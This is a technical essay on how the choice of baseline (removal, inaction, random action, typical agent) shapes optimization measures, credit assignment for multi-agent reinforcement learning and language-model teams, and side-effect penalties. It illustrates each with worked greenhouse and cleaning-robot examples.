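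Eventually, every new model may exceed the threshold, including models that anyone can download. The fixed comparison would still show that the total risk is high, but not whether holding back one more release would make a difference. A comparison with the models already available is better for judging that. The fixed year is still the safer choice for deciding when safeguards are necessary, because a developer can't meet the standard just by waiting for others to lower it.

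A developer can also define the baseline by a condition, such as the absence of significant help from AI, rather than by a particular year. The threshold in Anthropic's policy for AI speeding up AI research originally referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" (Anthropic, 2026). The July 2026 version depends on whether progress is, or will be, twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. If AI capabilities would normally grow ninefold in a year by some measure, double the rate means growth of about 81-fold. AI's own contribution can't raise this baseline, so a gradual speed-up would eventually cross the threshold even if no single year were twice as fast as the last. But the more of the research AI does, the harder it becomes to estimate how fast people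 would have progressed without it.

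## How the choice of baseline changes the verdict

The greenhouse controller heats all night and saves six of the eight plants. The table compares this result with each of the four baselines.

| Baseline | Plants saved under the baseline | Controller's effect in plants | Controller's score in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removal (the backup thermostat runs) | 7 | −1 | 0 |
| Inaction (the controller sits idle) | 2 | +4 | infinite |
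| Random action (four equal odds) | 4 on average | +2 | 1 |
| Typical agent (one of the eight keepers) | 6 on average | 0 | 0.19 |

An owner who looked only at the removal baseline would return the controller. An engineer who compared it with an idle controller would conclude that the heating program works, though the infinite score means only that an idle controller never saves six plants. Compared with random action, the controller seems modestly competent, because heating all night saves two more plants than the average action, but half of the available actions do at least as well. Someone considering replacing a keeper would find the controller unremarkable, since seven in eight keepers match or beat it.

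These people could agree on every fact and still argue about whether the controller is any good. Their verdicts don't conflict, because they answer different questions.

Other reference points lead to other verdicts. Marklund and colleagues define the best-case and worst-case values as the expected results of the best and worst policies available to someone who knows exactly how the world works and what the designer wants. In the greenhouse, these are eight plants and zero. The controller is therefore suboptimal by two plants, but six plants better than a malicious expert. It is also detrimental, because the greenhouse would have kept seven plants without it. If a greenhouse arranged without regard to anyone's wishes had four living plants on average, the controller's result would be a third of the way from the removal baseline to that level, which counts as a third of a catastrophe. This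 sounds too strong for one dead plant because the example treats the greenhouse as the whole world. In a world with many other things of value, the same loss would be a tiny fraction of a catastrophe.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) draw a more sceptical conclusion from such difficulties. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from a system's behaviour or by probing its internal states, and suggest studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations instead. Abel and colleagues point out that a reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour, so an observer needs some further principle to pick out the meaningful goals.

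These arguments are mostly about which goal to attribute to a system. Once people agree on a goal, such as saving plants, the dependence on a baseline is less of a problem. Two people who compare the controller with an idle one will both get +4, regardless of their opinions about controllers. A car's speed also depends on a reference point, and drivers have no trouble using the road as theirs.

### How bits can reverse a ranking

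Suppose a second controller tosses a coin every night and saves eight plants on heads and two on tails. It saves five on average, one fewer than the steady controller. This gap in plants is the same under every baseline, because changing the baseline adds the same amount to both scores. If the scores are in bits, either controller can score higher depending on the baseline, as with the gambler and the steady system.

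| Baseline | Always saves 6 | Saves 8 or 2 on a coin toss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random action | 1 bit | 1.21 bits |
| Saves 2 with probability 3/4 and 8 with probability 1/4 | 2 bits | 1 bit |

When the baseline is random action, saving eight plants scores 2 bits, because one action in four does as well. Saving two scores 0.42 bits, because three actions in four do at least that well. The coin-tossing controller's score is the average of these two, which is higher than the steady controller's score.

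The other baseline could describe a neighbour who visits on one night in four and heats at the right hours. Then at least six plants survive only if the neighbour comes, so the steady controller scores 2 bits every night. The coin-tossing controller also scores 2 bits on heads, but it scores zero on tails because at least two plants would have survived anyway.

In general, the steady controller earns more bits when

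P(8 plants) × P(at least 2) > P(at least 6)²

where all three probabilities come from the baseline. For random action the left side is 3/16 and the right side is 4/16, so the coin-tossing controller wins. For the neighbour the two sides are 4/16 and 1/16. The eight human keepers favour the coin-tossing controller by a wide margin, with 1 bit against 0.19, because most of them save six plants and only two of them save eight. Saving six earns little when the baseline usually does it. When the baseline saves six or more only by saving all eight, a steady six earns as much as a perfect night.

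A developer who chose the baseline after the test could therefore make either controller win. The ranking is meaningful only if the developer fixes the baseline beforehand, for reasons unrelated to the results.

### Six conditions on a measure

A better formula might avoid such reversals. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 work by Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, looks for one. They hoped for something like Claude Shannon's information theory, which turned a vague idea into a quantity measurable in bits.

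They took as given a default distribution p, the distribution q of outcomes that the system's action produces, and a utility function u. They listed six conditions that a measure of optimization should meet for every choice of p, q and u.

1. A tiny change in the probabilities or utilities changes the score only a little.
2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
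3. Adding the same number to every utility leaves the score unchanged.
4. The score is zero if q has the same expected utility as p.
5. A higher expected utility always earns a higher score.
6. If a system chooses between two distributions by tossing a weighted coin, its score is the weighted average of their scores.

The second and third conditions are there because a utility function has no natural unit or zero point. The sixth lets us score each outcome separately and then average the scores, as people do with bits.

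MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel proved that a measure meets all six conditions only if it has the form

score = (E_q[u] − E_p[u]) / c

Here c is a positive number that sets the unit. It can depend on the default distribution and the utility function, but not on what the system did. The formula is the expected-utility difference in different units.

The proof starts from the sixth condition, which makes the score an average over outcomes, so each outcome x has a number f(x). The fifth condition requires averages of f to rank all gambles in the same order as averages of u. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern implies that two functions whose averages rank all gambles alike can differ only in their unit and zero point. The fourth condition fixes the zero point at the default's expected utility, which leaves only the unit to choose.

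One could set c to the gap between saving eight plants and saving none. This divides the effects in the table by eight, so the controller scores −1/8 against removal, 1/2 against inaction, 1/4 against random action and 0 against a typical keeper. One could instead divide by the standard deviation under the default, much as AlexMennen suggested for random options. This fails when the default is the idle controller, because a certain outcome has a standard deviation of zero.

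The theorem doesn't rule out a cleverer choice of c that would reveal something new. But MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel also wanted a measure to be interesting, meaning that it shouldn't merely repeat expected utility. They took the theorem as fairly strong evidence that no measure could both meet the six conditions and be interesting.

Bits meet the second, third and sixth conditions and fail the rest. As the coin-tossing controller showed, a controller with lower expected utility can score more bits. Like the mouse that moves at random, a controller that acts at random still scores above zero against the random baseline, averaging 0.85 bits. The score can also jump. If doing nothing were almost as good as heating all night, the steady controller would still score 1 bit against random action, but if the two results were exactly equal, its score would fall to 0.42.

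An older proposal by Alex Altair leads to a formula that fails only the third condition. The formula divides the gain in expected utility by the absolute value of the default's expected utility. If we count surviving plants, the controller's score against removal is (6 − 7)/7, or about −0.14. If we instead count each dead plant as −1, the score is (−2 + 1)/1 = −1. This makes the damage look seven times as large, even though the night and the preferences are the same.

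One commenter questions the fourth and fifth conditions with the example of a person who wants as much income as possible and could either take a menial job or rob someone at gunpoint and get away with it. The job pays more, so under the fifth condition it must count as more optimization, although the robbery may be harder to pull off. The commenter suggests that a measure should perhaps reflect how difficult a result is to achieve rather than how desirable it is. One reply in defense of the conditions is that we may want to give credit only for useful optimization. On this view, someone who robs banks without enjoying it or making much money from it is not very impressive at pursuing their own goals, however hard the robberies are.

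Bits measure difficulty, while the six conditions describe a measure of benefit. An owner choosing between controllers should care about benefit, but difficulty is more useful to someone who wants to know what else a system might be able to do.

### The least disturbance that would do as well

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel then gave up the sixth condition and tried a suggestion from the mathematician Scott Garrabrant. It starts with a measure of how much an action disturbs the world, whatever anyone's goals are. A system's score is the smallest disturbance of the default that would achieve an expected utility at least as high:

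score = min D(p‖p′), over all p′ with E_p′[u] ≥ E_q[u]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of log₂(p/p′) under p. A controller that repainted the greenhouse as well as heating it would disturb the world more, but it would receive no higher score, because a smaller change would have saved as many plants.

With an idle controller as the baseline, two plants are certain to survive. The smallest change that raises the average to six keeps a probability of 1/3 on two survivors and moves the remaining 2/3 to the best outcome, eight. The average is then 2/3 + 16/3 = 6, and the score is the divergence, −log₂(1/3), or 1.58 bits.

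If expected utility falls, the formula above gives zero. A second term then subtracts the smallest disturbance of the system's own results that would raise expected utility to the default's level. Against the removal baseline, the controller's result would have to change from a certain six plants to an even chance of six or eight to match the default's average of seven, so the controller scores −1 bit.

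| Baseline | Bits of optimization | Garrabrant's measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removal | 0 | −1 |
| Inaction | infinite | 1.58 |
| Random action | 1 | 0.33 |
| Typical agent | 0.19 | 0 |

The signs now agree with the effects in plants, and damage no longer gets a score of zero. The steady controller ranks above the coin-tossing one under both baselines, scoring 0.33 to 0.07 against random action and 0.52 to 0.19 against the visiting neighbour. No default distribution could reverse this order, because the measure meets the fifth condition.

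However, this measure has a flaw at the top of the scale. The average can be eight plants only if all eight are certain to survive. That distribution gives zero probability to outcomes that are possible under the default, so the divergence is infinite. A perfect controller would therefore score infinity against all four baselines, even random action, against which its score in bits is a sensible 2. Swapping p and p′ in the formula would restore the 2 bits, but any improvement on an idle controller would then score infinity. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel mention that other measures of disturbance are possible.

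Without the sixth condition, a single night has no score to average with other nights' scores. The coin-tossing controller's score of 0.07 bits describes its whole distribution of results, so an analyst can't calculate it without knowing how often the controller saves eight plants and how often it saves two.

Neither the conditions nor Garrabrant's formula helps anyone choose the default distribution, since both apply equally to good and poor choices. The same is true of newer definitions. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) defines an optimizer as a function that takes a goal, an amount of optimizing power k, and an initial distribution over states of the world, and returns a new distribution. At k = 0 the distribution is unchanged, and as k grows, probability concentrates on states that the goal rates highly. The definition doesn't specify whether the initial distribution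 should describe a world left to itself or one run by ordinary people.

Observation can sometimes establish the baseline. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) measures the influence of an AI adviser against how the same person would act without it. Before first deploying the adviser, one could in principle watch how the person behaves. But a person who has relied on the adviser for some time may not return to their old habits when it is gone. The paper therefore holds the original baseline fixed and leaves changes in it to future work.

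### Convergence despite disturbances

Flint's definition of optimization tries to avoid the problem by not replacing anything. In an optimizing system, the configuration of some part of the world tends to move towards a small set of targets from any starting point in a much larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when disturbed. Flint treats whatever does the optimizing and whatever it acts on as one system.

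One of his examples is a program that calculates the square root of 2. It starts with a guess and repeatedly adjusts it so that its square gets closer to 2. If somebody overwrote the guess while the program was running, the program would still end up at about 1.414. Anyone can check this with only the program and a few interruptions, a kind of test that the bottle cap fails.

In the greenhouse, the verdict depends on which disturbances one tries. If someone opens the door for a minute and closes it again, the backup thermostat soon brings the air back to its target temperature. A heater that stays on all night passes this test too, because the air settles wherever the heater's output balances the heat lost through the glass. If the night turns five degrees colder and stays that way, the thermostat heats more and holds its target. The constant heater fails this test, because its greenhouse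 settles about five degrees lower.

Researchers found the same dependence when they tried to make Flint's definition precise in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. They call a pattern robust if it reaches its target in every environment in a specified set. A block of four live cells recovers if it loses any one of them, but a single live cell added next to it can destroy it. The researchers at first counted the empty board as an optimizing system, because an isolated cell added to it dies at once and leaves it empty again. They withdrew this when they realised that every finite pattern would qualify by the same standard.

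Varying the circumstances is still a counterfactual exercise, but it tests the same system on a different night, whereas the baselines replace or remove the system on the same night. Varying the circumstances is often easier, since anyone can open a greenhouse door, and weather records show how often severe frosts occur. An owner can therefore choose disturbances by how likely they are, while choosing a substitute for the controller takes more judgement.

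The need for a baseline is clearer when measuring how strong an optimizer is. Flint's definition requires the basin to be much larger than the target, and comparing their sizes requires a way of counting configurations. A program that sets a row of n switches to "off", whatever their starting positions, takes 2ⁿ starting configurations to a single target. That would be worth n bits if all the configurations counted equally, but then adding ten switches that nobody uses would add ten bits. To prevent this, an analyst has to give the starting configurations different weights or leave some out, which amounts to choosing a default distribution.

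The definition also includes systems that few people would call optimizers. Heat in a metal bar, for example, flows until the temperature is even, from almost any starting pattern. *Defining optimization* accepts that most definitions count such cases and calls them boring. It adds that optimization interests people because it is unusual, surprising or impressive. But whether something is surprising depends on what one expected.

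The definition also excludes some capable systems. A commenter describes an AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a particular position for as long as possible, and which stops trying once anything disturbs the pieces. Its target is no smaller than its basin, so it doesn't qualify, even if it keeps many people away from the board. A removal baseline would detect its influence if somebody would otherwise have moved the pieces.

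Flint's approach evaluates the greenhouse as a whole and doesn't divide the credit between the controller and the rest. Another commenter proposes that an object solves a task if adding it to the task's surroundings turns them into an optimizing system. This is a natural extension, but it relies on the removal baseline, because "adding" the object implies a comparison with the same surroundings without it.

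### Movement up an ordering

Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, defines optimization as the movement of a system's state up an ordering over time. The ordering ranks states from worst to best by some criterion, which need not be anyone's preference. The test for whether optimization has occurred compares the later state with the earlier one and uses no counterfactual. Altair treats bits as a measure of how much optimization occurs, not as part of the definition, much as an object's length is not part of what makes it an object.

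The amount of movement is the difference between two scores in bits:

relative optimization = Ω(later state) − Ω(earlier state)

Ω(x) is the number of bits that state x scores against the default distribution. Suppose somebody wants three coins to show heads. If only one does, Ω is −log₂(7/8), or 0.19, because seven of the eight arrangements have at least one head. If all three do, Ω is 3. Turning over the two tails therefore scores 2.81 bits. A change for the worse has a negative score, and no change scores zero.

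This measure uses the starting state as its baseline, which suits systems that build something but underrates those that prevent a loss. All eight plants are alive at dusk. If the probabilities come from random action, the greenhouse starts the night at 2 bits. If the controller heats at the right hours, the greenhouse is still at 2 bits at dawn, so a perfect night scores 0. Heating all night scores −1, although it saves four plants that would have died if the controller had done nothing.

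Altair's remedy is to subtract the average change in the state across a chosen set of starting conditions. In the deterministic systems that Altair studies, a controller's program is part of the starting state, so the set can include greenhouses with different controllers. Choosing the set therefore still involves choosing between a random baseline and an inaction baseline. With one greenhouse for each of the four actions (the random baseline), the average change is −1.15 bits and the controller scores +0.15. With only idle controllers (the inaction baseline), the average change is −1.58 bits and the score is +0.58.

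The verdict also depends on when the outcome is measured. At midnight, before the cold has killed anything, every controller scores 0. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* argues that an ordering alone doesn't determine whether to judge the state at a fixed time, at its best moment or at its worst. Altair answers that only the latest state matters, because its value makes the values of earlier states irrelevant. That works for a greenhouse at dawn, but it gives no guidance on when to stop watching a system that runs indefinitely.

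Altair acknowledges the need for a default distribution and asks of any measured surprise, "with respect to what expectation?" In one of the draft's examples, space probes land on a foggy planet and roll together into clusters. This would greatly surprise an observer who expected them to stay where they landed, but someone with a map of the planet's craters would have predicted it, and the probes would score very low against that person's expectations. In another example, a rocket brings samples from the planet to Earth. The baseline could treat every place in the space around both planets as equally likely, or include only outcomes that release the energy in the rocket's fuel. Altair concludes that there isn't always a clear, objective way to measure optimization.

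Even the verdict on whether optimization occurred at all depends on probabilities, because any state ranks first in some ordering, just as any behaviour fits some goal. Altair addresses this problem in *Draft: Detecting optimization* with a comparison to coin tosses. Suppose one coin in 10,000 has heads on both sides. A fair coin produces 20 heads in a row about once in a million tries, so after such a run the odds are roughly 100 to 1 that the coin has two heads. Any particular irregular sequence of 20 tosses is just as improbable for a fair coin. One could imagine a coin made to produce exactly that sequence, but there are about a million equally arbitrary coins to imagine, and each is so unlikely in advance that it is no better an explanation than a fair coin.

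In the same way, a state is evidence for an optimizer only if it looks special rather than arbitrary. Altair suggests judging how special a state is by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of arbitrary orderings, but it works by comparing the hypothesis that there is an optimizer with the hypothesis that the system reached its state by chance. Judging the chance hypothesis requires a model of how the system usually behaves, so even deciding whether there is an optimizer depends on a baseline.

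Using program length as the measure reduces the role of the observer's beliefs. In *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, Daniel C applies it to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts gas molecules by opening and closing a small door. The demon has to record what it has done, so the free space in its memory limits how much more sorting it can do. Daniel C argues that this capacity shouldn't change when an outside observer learns something about the memory. He therefore measures the memory's contents by the length of the shortest program that would reproduce them. The result depends on which computer runs the program, but he cites arguments that the difference is small for realistic computers.

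This is a fairly objective measure of what the demon can do, but not of what it has changed. A short description also doesn't make a state good, since "all eight plants are dead" is about as short as "all eight plants are alive". To find out how many of the living plants survived because of the controller, someone still has to work out what would have happened to them otherwise.

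## Baselines for crediting one member of a team

Engineers who train a team of AI agents often have only one score for the whole team. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. If every member receives the team's score as its reward, each member's reward depends partly on what its teammates did. For example, a robot that did nothing useful while its teammates worked well becomes more likely to do nothing again. Working out what each member contributed is called credit assignment.

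A difference reward compares the team's score with the score it would have had if one member had acted differently:

difference reward = G(the member's action, the others' actions) − G(a replacement action, the others' actions)

Here G is the team's score, and the replacement action is the baseline. The others' actions are the same in both terms, so anything they achieved independently cancels out.

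### Two robots and two rooms

Suppose two robots can each clean either the kitchen or the bedroom, and the team scores one point for each clean room. The first robot cleans the kitchen and the second cleans the bedroom, so the team scores two points.

Without the first robot, the team would have scored 1 instead of 2, so the robot's credit is 1 when the baseline is its absence. If it had chosen a room at random, it would have joined the second robot in the bedroom half the time, and the team would have scored 1.5 on average. Its credit against that baseline is 0.5. If the baseline is a fixed default room, its credit is 1 when the default is the bedroom and 0 when the default is the kitchen, the room it actually chose.

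The table also shows the credit the first robot would have received for cleaning the bedroom, with the second robot still there.

| Baseline | Credit for the kitchen | Credit for the bedroom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (the plain team score) | 2 | 1 |
| Absence | 1 | 0 |
| A room chosen at random | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Always the bedroom | 1 | 0 |
| Always the kitchen | 0 | −1 |

The kitchen is worth exactly one point more than the bedroom in every row. To see why, let b be any number that may depend on the others' actions but not on the member's own. For two possible actions x and y,

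[G(x, others) − b] − [G(y, others) − b] = G(x, others) − G(y, others)

The baseline cancels when two of a member's actions are compared, so it can't change which action is best or by how much. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, call such rewards factored, meaning that if a member raises its own reward by changing its action while the others keep theirs, the team's score rises too. This depends on simply subtracting the baseline, and it fails if the reward penalizes any deviation from the baseline, good or bad.

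The baseline still sets the zero point, which matters to anyone who uses the credit to judge the robot. An owner deciding whether to keep the first robot needs its credit against absence, but even that can mislead when applied to several members at once. If both robots clean the kitchen, each has a credit of 0, although the team would score nothing without them. If they earn one point by lifting a sofa that neither could lift alone, each has a credit of 1, and the credits add up to twice the score. The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids both problems by averaging a member's contribution over every order in which the members could join. But it requires a score for every subset of the team, and a team of 20 has over a million subsets.

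### Noise in learning

The baseline also affects how quickly an agent learns. Policy-gradient methods, a common family of learning algorithms, adjust the probabilities of an agent's actions after each attempt. If the first robot chooses the kitchen with probability p, the adjustment to p is proportional to

reward × (derivative of log π(chosen room) with respect to p)

where π(chosen room) is the probability of the room it chose. At p = 1/2, the derivative is +2 for the kitchen and −2 for the bedroom.

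| Baseline | Adjustment after the kitchen | Adjustment after the bedroom | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | +4 | −2 | +1 |
| Absence | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| A room chosen at random | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Always the kitchen | 0 | +2 | +1 |

The average adjustment to p is +1 in every row, but the amount of noise around it differs. With the plain team score, individual adjustments are +4 or −2 and only average out to +1 over many attempts. With the random baseline, the adjustment is +1 on every attempt.

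Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, give the general argument. The average contribution of a baseline b to the adjustment is

Σ π(a) × b × ∇log π(a) = b × ∇Σ π(a) = b × ∇1 = 0

where the sum is over the agent's actions and ∇ is the derivative with respect to the policy's parameters. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their sum can't change.

Teammates are often a much larger source of noise. Suppose the team also includes 100 robots in other buildings, each of which cleans its room on half of all days. The number of rooms they clean each day has a standard deviation of 5, while the first robot's choice changes the total by 1. A difference reward removes this noise because the other buildings' rooms appear in both terms. *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2001) compares the problem to paying employees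 in stock options. The options align employees' interests with the company's, but in a large company employees can hardly see how their own work affects the share price.

### A fixed replacement

Wolpert and Tumer's wonderful life utility replaces the member's action with a fixed one, which they call the clamping parameter. In their early work, the fixed action was a null action. The utility is named after Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what his town would be like if he had never been born.

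Wolpert and Tumer's method changes the agent's action in the record of what happened, leaves the rest of the record alone and recalculates the score. The others therefore don't react to the agent's absence, although they would in a world that had never contained it. In the greenhouse, the record shows the backup thermostat switched off all night, so the controller gets the +4 of the inaction baseline, not the −1 of the removal baseline. Wolpert and Tumer regard this as a strength, because the method requires only the record and the scoring rule, with no model of how the others would have behaved.

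One test of the method used a problem adapted from the economist Brian Arthur, in which 168 agents each choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with y visitors scores y × e^(−y/6), which peaks at six visitors. In separate runs, the agents learned from the total score for the week, from an equal share of their own night's score, or from the wonderful life utility with staying at home as the replacement for the agent's choice.

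Agents learned to produce the best possible outcome with either the total score or the wonderful life utility, with six visitors on each of six nights and the other 132 on the remaining night. But agents that learned from the total score took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as those that learned from the wonderful life utility. In an easier version where only one night counted, they took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as the others. These figures are averages over 50 runs.

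Agents that received equal shares did badly and got worse as they learned. A seventh visitor lowers a night's score from 2.21 to 2.18 but still receives a share of 0.31, so nights that are already full keep attracting people. The wonderful life utility gives the seventh visitor −0.03, the change in the night's score. An equal share isn't the team's score minus a baseline, so it isn't guaranteed to rank actions the way the team's score does.

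### Averaging over the agent's own choices

In their 2001 paper, Wolpert and Tumer showed that, under some simplifying assumptions, the replacement that makes learning easiest is an average over the actions the agent might have taken, weighted by how likely it was to take each one. They call the reward based on this average aristocrat utility, because it compares the agent's actual action with the average one. In the example of the two robots, this is the same as the random baseline if the first robot chooses each room half the time. If it already chooses the kitchen 90 percent of the time, the average score is 1.9 and its credit for the kitchen falls to 0.1. The robot contributes as much as before, but the baseline has risen with its skill. This doesn't matter for training, but it makes the credit a poor record of how useful the robot is.

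Aristocrat utility also has a circularity problem. An agent needs the probabilities of its own actions to calculate the average, but those probabilities change once it starts learning from the new reward. One workaround is to replace its action with a blend of all its options, even if no real agent could act that way. For the first robot, the blend would be half a robot in each room. Using the blend gives the same answer as averaging the scores if half a robot earns half a point for a room, but not if a half-clean room earns nothing.

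Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, tested aristocrat utility on a problem with many faulty measuring devices. Each device had an agent that decided whether to include it, and the goal was to choose a subset whose errors cancelled out as nearly as possible. With 100 devices, aristocrat utility did best on average over 1,000 runs. Agents that learned from the team's score did worse than a simple search that tried new combinations and kept any improvement. With 1,000 devices, aristocrat utility beat the simple search by a factor of up to 20. It was also the only method whose results improved faster than those of random selection as the number of devices grew. Wonderful life utility's results did not, so the choice of replacement can matter a lot for learning even though it never changes the ranking.

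COMA, an algorithm that Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, brought the same average to neural networks:

credit = Q(all agents' actions) − Σ π(b) × Q(b, the others' actions)

The sum is over the agent's possible actions b, and Q is the expected total of present and future rewards. A neural network called a critic learns Q during training, and its errors can cancel out the benefit of a good baseline. In one of Castellini and colleagues' tests, a team of predators on a 10-by-10 grid had to keep a randomly moving prey in sight. With five or eight predators, COMA did worse than agents that simply learned from the team's score. A method that used the same kind of average, but with a network that only had to predict the immediate reward, did much better. Castellini and colleagues point out that the average requires accurate estimates even for actions the agents rarely take. They tuned every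 method's learning rate on teams of three, so poorly chosen learning rates may explain some of COMA's trouble with larger teams.

### When an action changes what happens next

The ranking result requires that b not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. This condition is easy to violate when a task has several steps. Castellini and colleagues add up the difference rewards from all later steps and argue that this leaves the average adjustment unchanged. But they assume in their proof that the present action doesn't affect the later baselines, which isn't true in general.

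Suppose a robot can charge its battery today, and a charged robot will score 1 tomorrow whichever room it cleans. Tomorrow's score then equals the average score across the rooms it could clean, so tomorrow's difference reward is 0 and charging earns no credit. COMA avoids this problem by comparing the expected total scores that follow from today's choices. Castellini and colleagues' method still worked well in their tests, perhaps partly because in one of the two tasks a step in the right direction improved the score immediately.

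Teammates who act later cause the same difficulty. Suppose the first robot can either clean the hall for one point or unlock a door to two more rooms. If it unlocks the door, the second robot cleans both rooms for two points. Otherwise the second robot has nothing to do, so unlocking the door is better.

The simple average gives the wrong credit here if the first robot chooses each option half the time. When it cleans the hall, the second robot is idle, so the average over the first robot's options is (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5 and its credit is +0.5. When it unlocks the door, the calculation holds the second robot's work fixed at two clean rooms, so the average is (3 + 2) / 2 = 2.5 and the credit is −0.5. The 3 comes from an impossible case, in which the first robot cleans the hall while the second cleans two rooms behind a locked door.

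Wolpert and Tumer encountered this problem in 1999 with a version of the bar problem in which each leader had two followers, who always went on the same night as the leader. When the calculation replaced only the leader's action, leaders trained with some scoring rules learned to choose the worst night. Replacing the actions of everyone the leader influenced as well fixed this. In one experiment, the program started with randomly assigned guesses about who influenced whom, and the score got steadily worse. At week 500, it identified the two agents whose attendance was most closely correlated with each agent's, and began replacing their actions along with that agent's. The team soon reached the best possible score.

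Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, solve the problem for agents that act in a fixed order by letting the later agents react. Their sequential aristocrat utility gives an agent, on average, the following credit:

credit = E[score, given the earlier actions and the agent's own] − E[score, given the earlier actions only]

Both averages account for how the later agents would respond. The baseline depends only on what happened before the agent acted, so the ranking result holds again. In the locked-door example, the baseline is (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5, so unlocking the door earns +0.5 and cleaning the hall earns −0.5.

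If each agent's action adds a separate amount to the score, the credit splits into a direct and an indirect effect. Unlocking the door has a direct effect of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, because the robot gives up a chance to clean the hall. Its indirect effect is 2 − 1 = +1, because the second robot cleans two rooms instead of the average of one. The simple average includes only the direct effect. When Deshmukh and colleagues left out the indirect effect, their method did as well or slightly better in tests where later agents hardly responded to earlier ones, but worse when they responded strongly.

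### Teams of language models

Language models often work in sequential teams, where one model may plan a program, another write it and a third review it. Trying every alternative to one member's output would mean running the rest of the team again and scoring each result. COSAC instead fits a formula to the scores from a batch of real attempts. It then has the later agents generate imaginary continuations and uses the formula to estimate their scores.

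Deshmukh and colleagues first tested this on small artificial problems where they could calculate the exact credits. With 16 agents, the mean squared error of COSAC's credits was about a thirtieth of the error from giving every agent the team's score. More accurate credit led to better learning only in larger teams. They measured regret, which is how far a team falls short of the best score during training. With two agents, regret was slightly lower with the shared score (0.116) than with COSAC (0.125). With ten, it was lower with COSAC (0.102) than with the shared score (0.125).

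The formula for assigning credit has to suit the task. In one game, two agents won a point if their choices were both odd or both even and lost a point otherwise, so neither choice had any value by itself. A formula that gave each agent's action a separate value led to a regret of 0.144, worse than the 0.104 from using the shared score. Adding a term for every pair of actions lowered the regret to 0.084.

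In one test, four copies of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered ten science questions in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. When the copies were rewarded for agreeing on the correct answer, the average reward during training was 0.72 with COSAC and 0.66 with the shared score. When they were rewarded for individual correctness, the final reward was 0.90 with COSAC and 0.92 with the shared score, a difference within the margin of error.

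On ten programming tasks, a team with a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finalizer averaged 0.95 with COSAC and 0.87 with the shared score. Deshmukh and colleagues describe this as a 61 percent reduction in regret, but one task accounts for 81 percent of the gain. Without that task, the reduction is 24 percent, and COSAC scores higher on four tasks, lower on four and the same on one or two. The two methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 runs, so the main benefit was faster learning.

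 (The paper reports two ties, but its count then adds up to ten tasks, when only nine remain.)

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) use a removal baseline for a team of two in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*. A Thinker writes some reasoning about a maths problem, and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. The Thinker's credit is the team's result minus the Solver's result when it works alone. Unlike the wonderful life utility, this baseline lets the remaining member react to the absence by doing its own reasoning. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so its reward instead combines the team's result with its own result when working alone.

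The solo result is a valid baseline as long as it doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote in the attempt that earns the credit. Li and colleagues show that it reduces noise only if it is closer to the ideal baseline than zero is. They also argue that it discourages free-riding, because a Thinker whose reasoning changes nothing gets no credit. But the plain team score wouldn't reward such a Thinker on average either, since a baseline doesn't change the average adjustment. The solo result can instead remove the noise from lucky and unlucky attempts. Li and colleagues also reshape and normalise the credits, so the theory applies only approximately.

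The results are mixed. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, counterfactual credit beat the shared reward for all four models trained with one learning algorithm, by 1 to 2.2 percentage points. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, it raised one model's accuracy from 25 to 35 percent but lowered another's from 57.5 to 45. With a different learning algorithm, the model OLMo 3 scored 84.4 percent on MATH500 with counterfactual credit and 87 percent with the shared reward. Small gains are unsurprising in a team of two, where each member has only one teammate to add noise. Counterfactual credit also had an advantage in the comparison, because it used additional scored attempts by the Solver alone.

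## Baselines in penalties for an AI's side effects

The choice of baseline in a side-effect penalty influences which action scores highest, unlike the choice of baseline engineers subtract from a team's score to credit one member.

A side effect is a change that an AI makes to its surroundings without needing to for its task. If a robot has to cross a room with a vase in the middle, and its reward depends only on how quickly it gets across, it will knock the vase over. Its designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but they can't list everything else the robot should leave alone. Impact measures are an attempt to cover the whole list with one number. Krakovna and colleagues write the agent's total reward at each step as

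total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

Here d is the deviation, a measure of how far the current state is from the baseline state, and β is the weight of the penalty. They prefer a penalty to a strict ban because some tasks require irreversible changes. A robot that always had to be able to restore the starting state could never make an omelette. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the benefit of saving a few seconds by walking through the vase, but not the large reward for making the omelette.

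### Why the baseline changes behaviour

Suppose the greenhouse controller earns one point for each plant alive at dawn. Its penalty is two points for each plant above or below the baseline number. The table shows its total reward for each action. The last row uses the eight plants alive at dusk as the baseline.

| Baseline | Heats at the right hours | Heats all night | Does nothing | Opens the vents |
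| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removal (7 plants) | **6** | 4 | −8 | −14 |
| Inaction (2 plants) | −4 | −2 | **2** | −4 |
| Typical agent (6 plants) | 4 | **6** | −6 | −12 |
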